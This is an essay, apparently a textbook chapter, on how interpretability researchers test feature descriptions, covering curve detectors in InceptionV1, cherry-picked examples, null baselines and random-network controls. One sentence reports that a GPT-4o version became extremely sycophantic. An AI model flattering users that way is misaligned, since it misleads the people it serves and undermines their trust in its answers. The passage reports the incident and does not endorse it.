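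People also find weaker activity harder to predict. Their scores of about 80% on the two-photograph task came from pairs at the extremes of a unit's range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports that performance "breaks down dramatically" with less extreme pairs.

Some of what a unit does doesn't appear in its strongest examples. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes units that are more active when a concept is *absent*. A classifier might identify an Irish setter partly by the lack of a snout typical of other breeds, but the strongest examples would show setters with no sign that the other snouts mattered. Hesse and colleagues suggest also optimizing an image to make the unit as *inactive* as possible, which reveals what suppresses it. They point out that covering the full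 range of a unit's final output, as Oikarinen and Weng do, isn't enough, because many networks replace all negative values with zero before passing them on.

### When the concept is present but the feature is silent

Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity, because researchers have to find inputs that contain the concept without using the feature to find them. In July 2024, Anthropic's team tried this with features it had highlighted in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, another Claude model read 160,000 short passages and rated the concept's relevance to each from 0 to 10. The team found too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, but enough about brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions.

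The three highlighted features did not activate on most passages about their concepts. The brain science feature did not activate on a paragraph about axon growth in the central nervous system, and the tourist attraction feature did not activate on a description of Angkor Wat. People spot-checked such passages and confirmed that they were relevant. The team concluded that several features may together represent a broad topic, and that researchers should be cautious about saying that a single feature represents a concept.

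In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) got much more encouraging results from a narrower test. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, without describing the feature, and asked for ten similar ones. The sensitivity score was the share of new passages that activated the feature. For sparse autoencoders with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, the average score was between 0.85 and 0.87.

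Some features with clear patterns still failed to activate on many of the new passages. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Poor passages were not the cause. In a blinded check, people judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

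The two tests probably gave such different results because they measured different things. Most of the passages that Tian and colleagues gave the language model were top-activating examples, so the new passages stayed close to what a gallery would show. Anthropic's team started from the label, and "tourist attractions" covers far more than any ten examples do. Together, the results suggest that a feature usually responds to inputs like its strongest examples, but that a reader who relies on a short label will often expect it to respond to much more. Tian and colleagues also left out features that were rare or needed a longer passage to become active. This excluded 79% of features in the largest autoencoders, and the remaining features may be simpler than most.

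Training itself can make a feature inactive where its concept is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this process, called *absorption*. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But the training penalty grows with total activity, so the autoencoder does better if the "short" feature also encodes that the word begins with S and the general feature stays off. If each feature has an activation of 1, this cuts the penalty on that word from 2 to 1, and the reconstruction is just as good.

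Chanin and colleagues found a case like this in Gemma 2 2B, where a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". The top-activating examples of such a feature can all fit its description, because the words it misses never appear among them. Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in larger dictionaries, perhaps partly because these have more room for specialized features. For autoencoders with 65,000 features, the average was between 0.92 and 0.94.

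### A curve detector across its whole range

A study of curve detectors that Distill published in 2020 shows how much work it takes to go beyond the strongest examples. The researchers wanted to settle whether the units in InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves really do, and they separated several claims that a reader might run together:

- *Causality*: the units respond to curves themselves, and not to something that tends to accompany curves.
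- *Generality*: they respond to a wide variety of curves, largely regardless of colour, brightness, texture and radius.
- *Purity*: they have no meaningful second function.

"Curve Detectors" focuses on one unit, number 379 in layer 3b. The unit was active in 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly. Many of the images that activated it most strongly were of clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector.

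The researchers randomly sampled images from every level of the unit's activation, including negative values that the network later replaces with zero. The unit's response faded gradually as curves matched the one in its feature visualization less closely. The strongest activations came from curves like that one, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Images near zero tended to contain straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred orientation.

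Without seeing the activations, one of the researchers then sorted more than 800 of these images into curves, imperfect curves, curves that faced the wrong way and unrelated images. The four groups differed clearly in activation, and nearly all the strongest activations came from curves. But strong activations were so rare that they were invisible on a plot of how often each level occurred.

To give them a fairer weight, the researchers measured each level's contribution to the unit's expected activation. If $p(a)$ is how often activation $a$ occurs and $P(c \mid a)$ is the share of images at that level with label $c$, the contribution of $c$ is

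$$\frac{\int_{a>0} a\,p(a)\,P(c \mid a)\,da}{\int_{a>0} a\,p(a)\,da}.$$

An image with ten times the activation therefore counts ten times as much. A unit might have an activation of 10 on ten images, all showing curves, and an activation of 1 on a hundred images, ten of them showing curves. Curves would then make up 18% of the images by count but 55% by contribution, because the ten strong images together count as much as the hundred weak ones.

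For the real unit, curves and imperfect curves also made up 55%. The researchers call this measure conservative, because later parts of a network sometimes use only the highest value in a region. They think the other 45% consists of labelling errors and cases where noise activated the unit. They support this with pictures of what activated the unit in each image, which show subtle curves the labeller missed.

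This is the weakest step in the case for purity. The pictures visualize the earlier units that influenced the curve detector, and many of those units respond to lines and curves, so a picture might contain a curve even if a person couldn't find one in the photograph. The case would have been more convincing if a second labeller, who didn't know the hypothesis, had looked at the original images again.

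The researchers also drew their own curves, which strengthens the case for causality and generality because the drawings leave out surrounding objects such as clocks. Some drawings activated the unit by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image in the dataset. Changing the colour made little difference, and the unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii. However, barely perceptible changes in orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and the researchers describe the detectors as fragile.

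Sensitivity was the hardest thing to establish. The unit was weakly active or silent on most of the images labelled as curves, which would normally suggest that it misses most curves. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors, so they did not publish a precision–recall curve, which shows how precision falls as a detector catches more of its target. Suppose that a unit responds strongly to 0.1% of images, which are the only real curves in the dataset, and is silent on 89%. If the labeller mistakes 1% of the images in the silent group for curves, there will be almost nine false curves for every real one, and measured recall will be about 10% even though the unit missed no curves.

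That is a good reason to distrust the recall figure, but the unit's sensitivity on real photographs is still unknown. The drawings show only that it responds reliably to clean curves on a plain background.

The researchers expected to spend a week on these ten units but spent months. They still say that they understood the basics at first glance, and that a quick look at a unit's optimized image and dataset examples is usually enough to find its main function. Their first impression of the curve detectors was right. But they chose curves partly because curves are a small step from the edge detectors that everyone already accepted, so a first impression could easily be less reliable for a feature such as "deception". Nobody could spend months on every feature in a dictionary of millions.

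### What the curve family was missing

The researchers also claimed that the curve detectors, as a family, cover every orientation. Their plots for layer 3b showed gaps, which they explained partly by "double curve" units that respond to curves at two orientations. Later work found this part of the account incomplete.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found features for several of the missing orientations. No single neuron detects these curves, so the earlier researchers could not have found them by studying neurons one at a time. A double curve unit split mostly into three features, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty on activity, the feature for both curves shrank and the single-curve features grew. This suggests the feature for both curves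 came at least partly from a flaw in the autoencoder.

Gorton cites the BERT study as a reason not to rely on the strongest examples, and samples images at random from ten equal intervals of each feature's range. In this early report, Gorton presents examples without trying to prove a general trend. Gorton also trained the autoencoders more heavily on strong activations to save computation, so the features may fit weak activity less well.

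*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) revises this account further. The team, which includes one of the original curve-detector researchers, replaced the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with small groups of directions. Each group can represent a range of related properties, and a point within it specifies which one is present. They found that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 all read from one continuous structure. The structure can be pictured as a ring, where each point stands for a curve at a particular orientation and each detector responds to one stretch of the ring.

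If this is right, the gaps were stretches of the ring that no single neuron covered, and the number of curve detectors depends partly on how finely a method divides the ring. The earlier description of unit 379 would still be accurate, but the unit would be part of the network's representation of curves rather than a separate feature. Fel and colleagues present the general model behind their method as a hypothesis about how networks represent things, and do not claim that activations follow it exactly.

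## What a selected example can and cannot prove

"Curve Detectors" sampled images from unit 379's whole range of activity, which showed what images were typical of the unit but not whether the unit was typical of InceptionV1. Articles usually discuss a handful of units out of thousands, or features out of millions, and authors naturally choose ones that make their point well. How much this selection weakens an argument depends on what the authors claim and how often their method gives a good-looking result when there is nothing to find.

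### Cherry-picking, illustration and disclosure

*Cherry-picking* means offering examples as evidence for a general claim when favourable cases were more likely to be included than unfavourable ones and readers can't see what the author chose from. A researcher who scrolls through 500 units and writes about the one she can explain most easily may not think of this as selecting evidence.

A selected picture can be harmless as an illustration. An article might show a dog-head detector to explain what "detector" means, then support its claim with results from randomly chosen units. Without the picture, the article would be harder to follow, but its argument would be just as strong.

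With *disclosed selection*, authors show favourable cases but report how many they had to choose from and how they chose. Lindsey and colleagues did much of this when they reported success on about a quarter of their prompts. The caption in *Feature Visualization* that calls some images hand-picked is less helpful because it omits how many the researchers rejected.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give a formal definition for a different kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what change would have altered an automated decision. In their example, Alice learns that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob, who chose the explanation, had said that he preferred explanations with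 fewer changes, so by his own rule he should have given her the other one. If a scoring rule ranks every explanation $e$ that the procedure could produce for a case $x$, then $e$ is cherry-picked whenever

$$\operatorname{rank}_x(e) > 1.$$

By this definition, showing the best case is honest. That makes sense for Alice, who wants one explanation of one decision, but readers of an interpretability article want to learn about units they can't see. The definition is still useful because it defines cherry-picking relative to a rule that the author fixed beforehand. Without a fixed rule, an author could choose an explanation and then announce a rule that ranks it first. Hinns and colleagues show how easy this is with five possible explanations for another loan decision. One that doesn't mention gender ranks third by the number of changes but first by their total size. An interpretability researcher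 could also decide what counts as a "clean" unit after looking at the units.

Outsiders have trouble detecting cherry-picked explanations. In one test, the provider claimed only to minimize the number of changes, but secretly avoided explanations that involved sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full stated procedure would have found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and only eight in the first hundred. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the provider's choices in advance rather than trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) similarly argues that mechanistic interpretability researchers should set numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that they can't quietly replace the original claim with a weaker one if a result falls short.

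### How much a clean unit proves

A hypothetical example shows how selection affects evidence. Suppose 80% of meaningful units look clean, meaning their images or examples suggest one obvious description, and 1% of meaningless units also look clean by chance. One researcher thinks 60% of a network's units are meaningful, and another thinks only 5% are.

If they draw one unit at random and it looks clean, they can compare how probable this was on each view:

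$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.01}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.484}{0.0495} \approx 9.8.$$

An optimist might believe that 60% of 500 units are meaningful, and a sceptic that 5% are. The optimist should then expect about 242 units to look clean, and the sceptic about 25. If a randomly chosen unit looks clean, that favours the optimist by about 10 to 1. But if an article shows the best of the 500, that unit is practically certain to look clean under either view, so it favours neither. The same is true of a gallery of the ten best units.

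| Observation | Support for "60%" over "5%" |
|---|---|
| One unit drawn at random looks clean | about 10 to 1 |
| The best of 500 looks clean | 1 to 1 |
| The ten best of 500 all look clean | 1 to 1 |
| Ten units drawn at random, of which five look clean | about 4,000 to 1 |

The random sample in the last row is far better evidence than the gallery, though it would make a much less attractive figure because half of it is messy. An author could keep the gallery and get the same benefit by reporting how many of the 500 units looked clean.

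Random sampling doesn't fix a method that often makes meaningless units look clean. If half of the meaningless units looked clean, drawing one clean unit at random would favour the optimist's view by only 1.3 to 1.

### Claims that something exists

A selected example can be much better evidence for a more modest claim, such as that *at least one* of the 500 units is meaningful. Let $f$ be the chance that a meaningless unit looks clean and $N$ the number of units the researchers examined. If every unit is meaningless, the chance that at least one looks clean anyway is

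$$1 - (1-f)^N .$$

With $f$ at 1 in 100 and $N$ at 500, this is 99.3%, so finding a clean unit is almost no evidence that any unit is meaningful. With $f$ at 1 in a million, it is only about 1 in 2,000. If the network does contain a fair number of meaningful units, the best of 500 will almost certainly look clean, so finding one is evidence of about 2,000 to 1 that meaningful units exist. (If exactly one unit were meaningful, the figure would be about 1,600 to 1, because that unit has a 20% chance of looking messy.)

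When $f$ is very small, the strength of the evidence is roughly $1/(Nf)$, so a pattern that is convincing in a small network may prove nothing in a large dictionary. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. If a meaningless feature had a 1 in a million chance of looking as clear as the selected example, a search through all of them would find about 30 meaningless features that looked that clear.

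Measurements have the same problem as pictures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic when researchers scan many components or circuits and report the best. The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of candidates, so a researcher who would accept a 5% error rate for one unit should require 0.01% for the best of 500. This works only if researchers count every candidate they examined, including those that seemed too uninteresting to record.

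### The signal of structure

The best defence of hand-picked examples relies on $f$ being extremely small. Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that some patterns are so complex that they must reflect something real in the object under study. They call this the *signal of structure* and describe it as an informal counterpart to statistical significance. Researchers use a significance test to check whether the data fit a particular hypothesis better than chance. With the signal of structure, the researcher didn't predict the pattern, but it is too detailed to come from chance or faulty equipment.

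Olah and Jermyn's main example is Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawing of cells seen through a microscope. A lens can distort an image or add a flare, but it can't create rows of tiny compartments. Hooke's observation would therefore be just as convincing if he had looked at hundreds of other things, found them uninteresting and left them out. They apply the same argument to the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1 and to DeepDream, a technique that repeatedly changes an image to strengthen a network's response to it, until things like animal faces appear. They write that such results remain notable "even if they're cherry picked".

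They also explain why a young field may have to work this way. A nineteenth-century physicist who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, so no test of the items on the list could have found the answer. Interpretability researchers may be in a similar position, and a rich picture can suggest a hypothesis that nobody had thought to test. (Olah and Jermyn distrust many of the metrics that researchers use instead.)

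The argument holds only if the structure doesn't come from anywhere else. Olah and Jermyn concede that some saliency maps fail this condition because their structure comes mostly from the photograph. Such a map might still reveal something about the network, but researchers would need another argument to show that. The condition is harder to meet when more things contribute to a picture. The examples in a feature's gallery, for instance, are photographs or sentences with plenty of structure of their own, which helps explain why people found patterns in random directions in BERT as often as in neurons.

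The defence is sound as a claim about existence, and the formula above shows why. If $f$ is one in a trillion, it hardly matters whether Hooke examined ten specimens or ten thousand. But it is hard to know when $f$ is that small, and to say what the example shows to exist.

### Testing the defence on its own examples

The curve-detector weights are a good test case because they allow a rough calculation. Suppose the seven strongest weights in a five-by-five grid lie along a curve. There are 480,700 ways to choose seven positions out of 25. If 50 of these would pass as a curve, a grid of random weights would contain one about once in 10,000 times. Someone who looked through 500 random grids would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one, so a curve in the best of 500 grids would be respectable but not overwhelming evidence, about 20 to 1, that the pattern wasn't chance.

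The pattern is much better evidence than any one picture because it repeats. *Zoom In* (Olah et al.) reports that it holds for every pair of early and full curve detectors with similar orientations, and that the curve of weights rotates with the orientation the later unit detects. If three grids each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of matching their units by accident, the chance of all three matching would be 1 in a trillion. The chances might not be independent in a real network, since training could make neighbouring weights similar for some less interesting reason. But that similarity alone would not explain why the curves rotate in step with the units.

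DeepDream is a weaker case. Something about the animal faces in its images must be in the network, because they appear where the starting photograph has none. Neither the photograph's outlines nor any bias toward smooth shapes in the optimization procedure explains them. However, the faces don't establish what the network does with that information. Geirhos and colleagues built a network whose feature visualizations showed the *Mona Lisa*. That image is too complex to be an accident and came from structure inside the network, so it satisfies Olah and Jermyn's definition, but it had nothing to do with what the units detected in photographs.

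*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an observation like this is far from an explanation, because a network may contain information that it does not use. For example, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

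Showing that a part matters also doesn't reveal what it does. When scientists briefly silenced a brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing broke down at once, but when they destroyed the region permanently, the birds recovered. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other regions downstream, so the first experiment alone would have been misleading about the region's role. Hu and colleagues suggest that researchers state which operation they think a component performs, then predict what an intervention should change and what should stay the same.

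Of the seven arguments about curve detectors, the one based on the weights shows that the network contains an orderly arrangement. Those based on synthetic curves and the handwritten circuit test the more specific claim that this arrangement detects curves.

### The unmeasured chance of a false pattern

Researchers could estimate $f$ by applying their method where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis did not correct for making many comparisons. The paper argues that interpretability has similar problems. Its demonstration uses 300 sentences from film reviews and a version of BERT with random weights. Several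 summaries of the model's activity correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold and without correction.

The researchers say that example is easy to fix because correcting for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations. Harder cases involve effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network. The researchers recommend comparing results with suitable null baselines, and note that 20 random versions are enough to test a finding at the 5% level.

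For the signal of structure, 20 would be far too few. If people inspected $n$ meaningless units and none looked clean, they could be 95% confident only that $f$ is below about $3/n$. Inspecting 300 units would show that $f$ is below about 1 in 100, which is useless for judging the best of 500. Showing that $f$ is below 1 in a million would take about three million inspections. Researchers can rarely measure such a small $f$ by eye, so those who say that a pattern is far too complex to be chance have to argue from its details, as in the calculation with the grid of weights.

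This is less of a problem when a pattern is as detailed as Hooke's cells, but most figures in interpretability articles show much less detail. Ten passages that all mention tourist attractions are suggestive, but it isn't obvious whether a meaningless feature would produce such a list once in a million tries or once in ten. A null baseline can at least rule out the one-in-ten case.

Some methods avoid the issue by controlling the share of false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) tests whether features carry information about a particular task, and suggests that researchers could then report that at most 10% of 129 discoveries, or about 13 features, are false positives. This guarantee applies to the average over repeated analyses, so a particular list could contain more false positives. The method also doesn't show that anyone has described the features correctly.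 But it gives readers information about the whole list that no selection of examples could provide.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Olah and Jermyn would probably accept much of this distinction, since they admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. The remaining problem is how to tell when an article is no longer exploratory.

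### From "this exists" to "this is typical"

Olah and Jermyn's argument goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020). *Zoom In* compares pictures of a network's insides with the first views through a microscope, which hinted at a world nobody had studied. It reports that scientists made little use of microscopes for about fifty years, until Hooke published his drawings.

The comparison also shows the limits of a striking picture. Hooke's drawing proved that cells exist, but one drawing could not have supported the claim that cells are the basic unit of *all* living things, which Theodor Schwann made more than 170 years later, in 1839. Schwann also claimed that new cells form much as crystals do, which Olah and colleagues call "horribly wrong". They mention this to explain why they deliberately make strong claims that may turn out to be false.

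Olah and colleagues claim that the typical neuron, or in some cases the typical direction, is understandable. This is a claim about prevalence, and the article supports it with three detailed examples and a report that the researchers came to this view after thousands of hours of studying neurons. Those hours may have given them good grounds for confidence, because they also saw the neurons left out of the article. Readers see only the three examples and get no count of the other neurons, so they have to rely on the researchers' judgement. The researchers warn that the article may be giving "an overly rosy picture" and introduce polysemantic neurons as a major challenge. They also say their evidence that different networks learn the same features is anecdotal, though they found curve detectors in four kinds of vision model.

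Olah and colleagues answer the charge that circuit research is unscientific by arguing that claims about circuits are falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and for a small enough circuit the prediction can be worked out mathematically. Olah and colleagues accept that this rigour limits scope, because a claim about one circuit covers very little of the network, but they hope researchers will eventually be able to break claims about a whole model down into claims about circuits.

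This is a good answer for individual circuits, but it doesn't make the claim about the typical neuron falsifiable. A prediction about one circuit tests only the account of that circuit. To test the broader claim, researchers would have to draw neurons at random and decide beforehand what counts as understanding one. They would also have to limit the exception for directions, because otherwise someone could explain away any jumbled neuron by saying that the meaningful directions lay elsewhere.

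Ordinary language makes it easy to confuse a claim about some features with a claim about most of them. Templeton and colleagues' statement that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models" could mean that some of the features are interpretable or that most are. A few well-tested features are enough to prove that some are. Readers who have just seen several beautiful examples may well conclude that most are, even though no sentence in the article is misleading.

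### Casper's critique and the replies

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, criticized cherry-picking in a 2023 series of blog posts on interpretability for engineers. He accepted that examples help readers build intuition, but objected to articles that rely on a string of selected examples without rigorous testing. He compared the striking images at the top of *Feature Visualization* with random ones from a public collection and found the random ones much harder to describe. The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair, because the random images came from a deep layer of a different network, Inception-v4.

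Casper also criticized *Zoom In* for choosing a few circuits from a great many without correcting for the number of possibilities. He called its account of curve detection a great hypothesis and thought later work on the same circuit left little doubt about it. But he considered curve detection so simple a task that success there was little evidence that the approach would work on harder problems.

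Researchers can select tasks as well as examples. In the study of indirect objects in GPT-2 small, researchers concluded that the model finds the names in a sentence, removes any that appear twice and outputs the one that is left. Casper tried a story in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so this procedure would output "Alice". The model correctly answered "Charlie". The procedure may well describe how the model handles the sentences the researchers chose, but it evidently doesn't cover everything the model can do.

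More broadly, he worried that judging methods by their best results encourages researchers to develop methods that do well in the best case, whereas people who check AI systems for dangerous flaws need methods that work in ordinary and difficult cases.

Casper looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title at NeurIPS 2021, a major machine learning conference, to see how researchers evaluated their methods. There were four, and he judged that none evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. One paper said its heatmaps were obviously better than the alternatives, which was far from obvious to him. Another measured how well its heatmaps covered the important parts of an input, but did not connect this to any practical use.

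Casper selected papers by a fixed rule and reported all of them, which is a good way to avoid cherry-picking. But the rule produced only four papers, and even if half of all interpretability papers met his standard, four chosen at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of all failing it. He also judged the papers on practical usefulness, which differs from truth. One of the four developed a formal language for describing models and did not offer a tool. The survey therefore supports his complaint about weak evaluation more than his complaint about selected examples.

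In an interview with Casper about the posts, Filan (2023) suggested that a science of what happens inside networks could be valuable even without immediate applications. Casper agreed but gave three reasons to put more effort into applications: powerful AI might arrive soon, most interpretability research in AI safety was already about basic understanding, and practical tasks show more clearly whether the field is making progress. This is mainly a disagreement about priorities. Someone could accept everything Casper says about them and still think the curve-detector weights are excellent evidence of structure.

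Other defenders of interpretability emphasize the long-term value of theory. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) compares AI researchers who see no need for interpretability with structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear. But Potts concedes that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. When one version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, no analysis of its internal mechanisms helped find or fix it.

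Casper renewed his criticism in *EIS XIII* in May 2024, after Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. He wrote that the work relied on "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". He still considered it useful for science, but thought it had not shown that sparse autoencoders were competitive tools for finding and fixing flaws in models. A proof of concept only has to show that something can be done at least once, so a selected case can be enough. An engineer who wants to use the method to find flaws in models also needs to know how often it fails, which requires a sample that includes the failures.

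## Quantitative checks and their own weaknesses

Researchers can estimate how often a method fails by sampling units or features at random and counting the failures. Anthropic's interpretability team has done this since 2022, alongside the selected examples in its articles. Random sampling corrects for cherry-picking, but researchers can still count one thing carefully and then make a claim about something else.

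### Blind ratings of random units

Random sampling keeps authors from choosing favourable units. Blinding reduces a different bias, because a rater who knows a unit comes from the new method may try harder to find a pattern in it.

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used both to test a change to language model design. They gave the MLP layers a new activation function, SoLU, in which strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. For example, SoLU turns the activations (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). They hoped this would discourage a network from spreading one feature over many neurons.

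"Softmax Linear Units" tested whether an activation function called SoLU makes neurons easier to interpret. Some of its authors rated 60 neurons from each of ten models, without knowing which model each neuron came from. The models came in five sizes, with and without SoLU. The raters spent one or two minutes per neuron on about 20 passages of text that activated it strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it.

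The pooled 25-point gain for the four smaller model sizes has a 95% interval of about 16 to 34 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 9-point gain in the largest model has an interval of about −8 to 26 points, so SoLU may have made no difference there, which a gallery of SoLU neurons could not have shown.

The percentages also depend on the rater. One of the three raters found only about 20% of the ordinary neurons interpretable, while the other two found about 40%. The stricter rater was apparently less willing to ignore small activations. Blinding makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't settle how strict a rater should be.

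A more serious problem is that Elhage and colleagues chose neurons at random but showed raters only examples that activated each neuron strongly. In a later note, they say they have become "more pessimistic about this metric". They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least when researchers optimize for clean strong activations, as SoLU may do. A normalization step after SoLU can enlarge small activations again, so features could survive in weak activity that the raters never saw.

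Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) corrected this in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features. They trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, then divided each feature's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each. A rater formed a single description of the whole feature and scored each interval against it, giving up to 14 points. The score covered how confident and specific the description was, how well the examples fitted it, and whether the feature made suitable next words more likely.

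Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron.

The study relied on one rater, who had helped design the scoring system. The blinding may have been imperfect, since autoencoder features are inactive on most text and the rater could have learned to recognize them from this pattern. The researchers also left out 168 features that were never active and 292 that were extremely rare, and they report that almost none of the rare ones are interpretable. But the rare features make up only about 7% of those that were ever active, so including them would barely have changed the median. The gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale is also much larger than these problems could easily explain. The result is good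 evidence that the typical feature in this dictionary makes more sense to a person than the typical neuron does, though only in a very small model.

### Predicting activations from a description

A rater can feel confident about a wrong description. A stricter test is to hide the activations and see whether someone can predict them from the description alone. Researchers at OpenAI introduced an automated version in 2023, in which language models write the description and make the predictions.

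In Bricken and colleagues' version, Claude described a feature from examples of its activity, then used the description to predict the feature's activation on new text. The researchers used rank correlation to compare the predictions with the true activations on 60 nine-token passages per feature, or 540 tokens. About half of the passages came from across the feature's activation range.

The choice of test passages can greatly change a description's score. Suppose a feature is most active on dates but also responds, less strongly, to recipes, and someone describes it as a "date" feature. If the test uses five date passages with an activation of 10 and five random passages with an activation of 0, the description predicts the activations perfectly and the rank correlation is 1. If the five active passages instead have activations of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and only the strongest is about dates,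 the description predicts activity on only that passage and the rank correlation falls to 0.56.

The original OpenAI method mixed top-activating examples with random ones. When a feature is rarely active, this mostly tests whether the description separates strong activity from none. Researchers still use this design. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted it to images by having one model caption small patches of each photograph and another predict which patches activate a feature. Half of their test photographs were among the feature's strongest examples and half were random.

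Claude predicted the activity of features better than that of neurons. Bricken and colleagues also tested the descriptions against each feature's effect on the model's output, which the autoencoder had never received during training. Given a description, Claude judged whether the feature makes a particular word more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is harder to dismiss as a pattern in the text, because the description has to fit what the model does next, though Claude still misjudged about a quarter of the words for features.

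For a few features, a short program can replace the language model. Text in Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the one-layer model's training data, but 81% of the tokens on which one feature is active. The share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this feature because it was easy to test. No simple program could recognize another of their examples, text about fantasy games.

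### A random network with good scores

A high prediction score shows that a description fits. Readers may also take it as evidence that the network *learned* the feature, and a null baseline can test whether it did.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on copies of the models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. These copies can't do anything useful with language. As a further control, they replaced a trained model's usual representation of each token with random noise, so that even a repeated word had a different representation each time.

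The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. A language model read a description of each feature and some passages with certain words marked, then judged whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. They reported the chance that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, which would be 50% if the model were guessing.

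The noise control scored close to 50%, so the test detects when there is nothing to describe. But at the largest model size, the curves for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

A random network can score so well because some of its features are active on a particular word regardless of its meaning. One was active on "trainers", whether it meant coaches or running shoes. Another was active on "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Anderson". A random network scrambles the representation of each word, but it scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find it. A description such as "the word *trainers*" is accurate and its high score is correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the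 network had learned a concept.

Heap and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a word's representation is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of mostly inactive properties, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon,$$

which has the same form with new directions $WD$. The sparse list $z$ has survived. In toy experiments, they also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were, and they leave open which effect matters more.

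They did find a measurement that separates trained from random networks. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those features were more abstract. In random networks it stayed low. High entropy isn't enough by itself, since the noise control had it too. But only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

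When a random model scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score is almost no evidence of learning, because researchers would probably have got a similar score without any training. It is still evidence that the descriptions fit. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones, but that an average score can't show this. They also point out that other researchers found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones.

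### An autoencoder with random parts

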